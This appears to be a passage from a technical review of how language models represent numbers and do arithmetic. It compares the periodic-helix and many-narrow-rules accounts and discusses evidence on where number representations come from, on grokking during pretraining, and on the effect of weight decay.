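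These intervention tests show that the periodic form persists in models thousands of times larger than the toy, but they don't establish that the models use the same algorithm. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that would combine sines and cosines into those of *a* + *b*. The helix for *a* + *b* accounted for less of the behaviour in Llama than in the other two models, perhaps because Llama has gated MLPs. For some other tasks, including integer division, the helix worked less well than a general-purpose summary of the same vectors, so the models' representations of numbers probably have structure that the helix leaves out.

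### Many narrow rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied two of the same models, GPT-J and Pythia 6.9B, together with Llama 3 8B and 70B, and reached a different conclusion. They argue that language models do arithmetic by adding up the effects of many simple rules, each carried out by individual neurons. For example, one neuron in Llama 3 8B fires for subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180 and raises the scores of numbers in that range. Other neurons respond when the first number is even, or when the result leaves a particular remainder when divided by a given number.

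They first found a circuit in Llama 3 8B that accounted for 96% of the model's performance on the four basic operations. Within it, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough to get most answers right. They matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to types of rule. A neuron matched a rule if the rule covered at least 60% of the prompts that activated the neuron.

Removing all the neurons for one type of rule lowered accuracy by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, on prompts that the rule covered, and by less on other prompts. The drop was limited because each answer depends on several types of rule. Removing neurons from all the rules that applied to a given prompt lowered accuracy much more than removing the same number from rules that didn't apply.

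The two accounts partly describe the same thing in different terms. A neuron that fires when the result ends in 8 follows a narrow rule, but its activation also repeats with period 10. The formula that Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted to each neuron has 27 parameters and includes linear terms and all four periods, so it can roughly describe many neurons that Nikankin and colleagues would say follow rules. A good fit therefore doesn't show that a neuron is tuned to a single frequency, as most neurons in the toy model are.

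The disagreement is about whether the neurons carry out one coordinated calculation or make separate contributions that happen to favour the right answer. Removing neurons can't settle this, because accuracy would fall under either account. Nikankin and colleagues accept that models use periodic features but regard them as only part of the mechanism. The choice of model may also matter, because their main example was a Llama model and the helix account is weakest in Llama.

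### Where the periods come from

The strongest evidence on the origin of the periodic form comes from a retraining test in *Convergent Evolution* (2026). Fu, Zhou and colleagues trained models with about 300 million parameters on roughly 10 billion tokens of educational web text, changing the data, architecture or optimiser.

They tested whether the number embeddings contain strong waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10, and whether a linear classifier could read a number's remainder from its embedding, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. The waves were weak evidence because they appeared in every model trained on text, in much older word embeddings and even in a plain count of how often each number occurs. An LSTM, an older type of recurrent network, had a stronger wave with period 10 than the transformer, but the classifier did no better than chance on its embeddings.

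Reading off the last digit was a much more demanding test, and the result depended heavily on the training data.

| Change to the training data or context | Score for the last digit |
|---|---|
| None | 85 |
| Up to eight numbers can interact | 77 |
| Context of 64 tokens | 72 |
| No two numbers can interact | 45 |
| Context of two tokens | 41 |
| Numbers taken from other documents | 29 |
| Each number replaced by a random one, with overall frequencies unchanged | About 0 |

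The waves remained after all these changes, so the frequencies of the numbers are enough to produce them. A usable representation of the last digit also requires information about nearby words and other numbers. The optimiser had a smaller effect. The transformer scored 85 with Muon and 72 with AdamW, while Mamba-2, a different architecture, scored slightly higher with AdamW than with Muon.

These results make the signature tests easier to interpret. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) reports wave-like representations in six models from three families. Its classifiers could also recover the numbers' values from the models' activations. This is stronger evidence of a usable representation than the waves alone, which could merely reflect how often each number occurs in text.

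Training on sums can also produce the periodic form, depending on how the tokenizer splits the numbers. Fu and colleagues trained 300M-parameter transformers from scratch on nine-digit addition. With up to three digits per token, each output token is a sum modulo 1,000, and the models learned to represent remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10 almost perfectly, which they did not do when every number was a single token. This agrees with the absence of waves in the GPT-2 XL model that Zhou and colleagues trained from scratch, which also had one token per number. The number base matters too, since models trained on sums in base 15 represented remainders modulo 3, 5 and 15 instead.

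Which remainders a classifier can read from a model depends on the model's size. For remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10, scores were close to 100 in released models from 124M to 671B parameters. For division by 3, the score was about zero in the 124M GPT-2, 34 in Llama 3.2 1B, 74 in the 3B version and almost 100 in Llama 3 8B. Size isn't the only factor, because a 2.8B Mamba model scored 99 and a 7B one only 49.

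### Is there a delay in language pretraining?

In the 300M transformer that Fu and colleagues tracked, number representations improved smoothly. Nikankin and colleagues also found gradual change in Pythia 6.9B. Its arithmetic neurons took on their final roles one after another between step 23,000 and the end of training at step 143,000, with no sign that they had replaced an earlier mechanism. Nikankin and colleagues did not analyse earlier checkpoints because the model was poor at arithmetic then, so a brief early phase of memorisation remains possible.

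Claims of delayed generalisation in language models mostly concern other abilities. In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) examined ten checkpoints of OLMoE, a 7B mixture-of-experts model that uses only some of its MLPs for each token. They counted a training passage as memorised once its loss was low and stable, and found that scores on related benchmark questions rose later. But a low loss doesn't show memorisation when a model sees most passages only once, because it may predict them well from general knowledge. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the loss on a passage can level off before the model trains on it. They also grouped questions by when the model began to answer them consistently, which by itself produces a jump in each group's scores.

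Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, object that this approach has no held-out comparison and that fine-tuning each checkpoint before testing confounds the result. They trained models of 35M, 60M and 130M parameters and tested whether they preferred a grammatical sentence to an ungrammatical one. They separated examples whose key phrase had appeared word for word in the training text from those whose key phrase had not. On five types of grammar, the 60M models reached 80% accuracy on the examples with seen phrases before those with unseen phrases. The lag was longer than in random splits of the same sizes. The 35M and 130M models generally showed the same order.

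This comparison is better controlled, but the words in phrases that appear in the training text are probably also more common, which could make those examples easier without any memorisation. The random splits don't control for that. Only the 130M model reaches the mid-scale range, and none of the experiments changed weight decay.

### Tests of weight decay and limited data

No published experiment appears to have varied weight decay in a mid-scale language model and then measured how the model represents or adds numbers. Fu and colleagues changed the content of the training data but kept weight decay at 0.01. The form found in the toy model also occurs in mid-scale models, but the cause of its late appearance remains untested there.

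Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, pretrained models of 0.5B to 4B parameters with different amounts of weight decay. More weight decay reduced overfitting and made some properties easier to decode with a linear classifier, and both results fit the toy model's explanation. Models pretrained with weight decay above the usual 0.1 also tended to perform better after fine-tuning on tasks that included mathematics. None of these measurements identifies a number circuit, but researchers could apply the helix and remainder tests to the same models without further pretraining.

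Fu and colleagues partly tested the effect of limited data at 300M parameters by training on about 500,000 single-token sums, repeated roughly 1,000 times. One of two AdamW runs fitted the training sums and generalised later, while the other didn't fit them. So delayed generalisation can occur in a network of this size, although two runs are too few to tell how often.

Weight decay may not have caused the delayed success in that run. If the researchers used the same AdamW settings as in their language experiments, each step shrank the weights by at most 0.0003%, compared with 0.1% in the toy model. Repeating the experiment with several levels of weight decay and training on different shares of the possible sums would test both causes found in the toy model. Each run would need 3 billion tokens, less than a third of what the 300M language models used.
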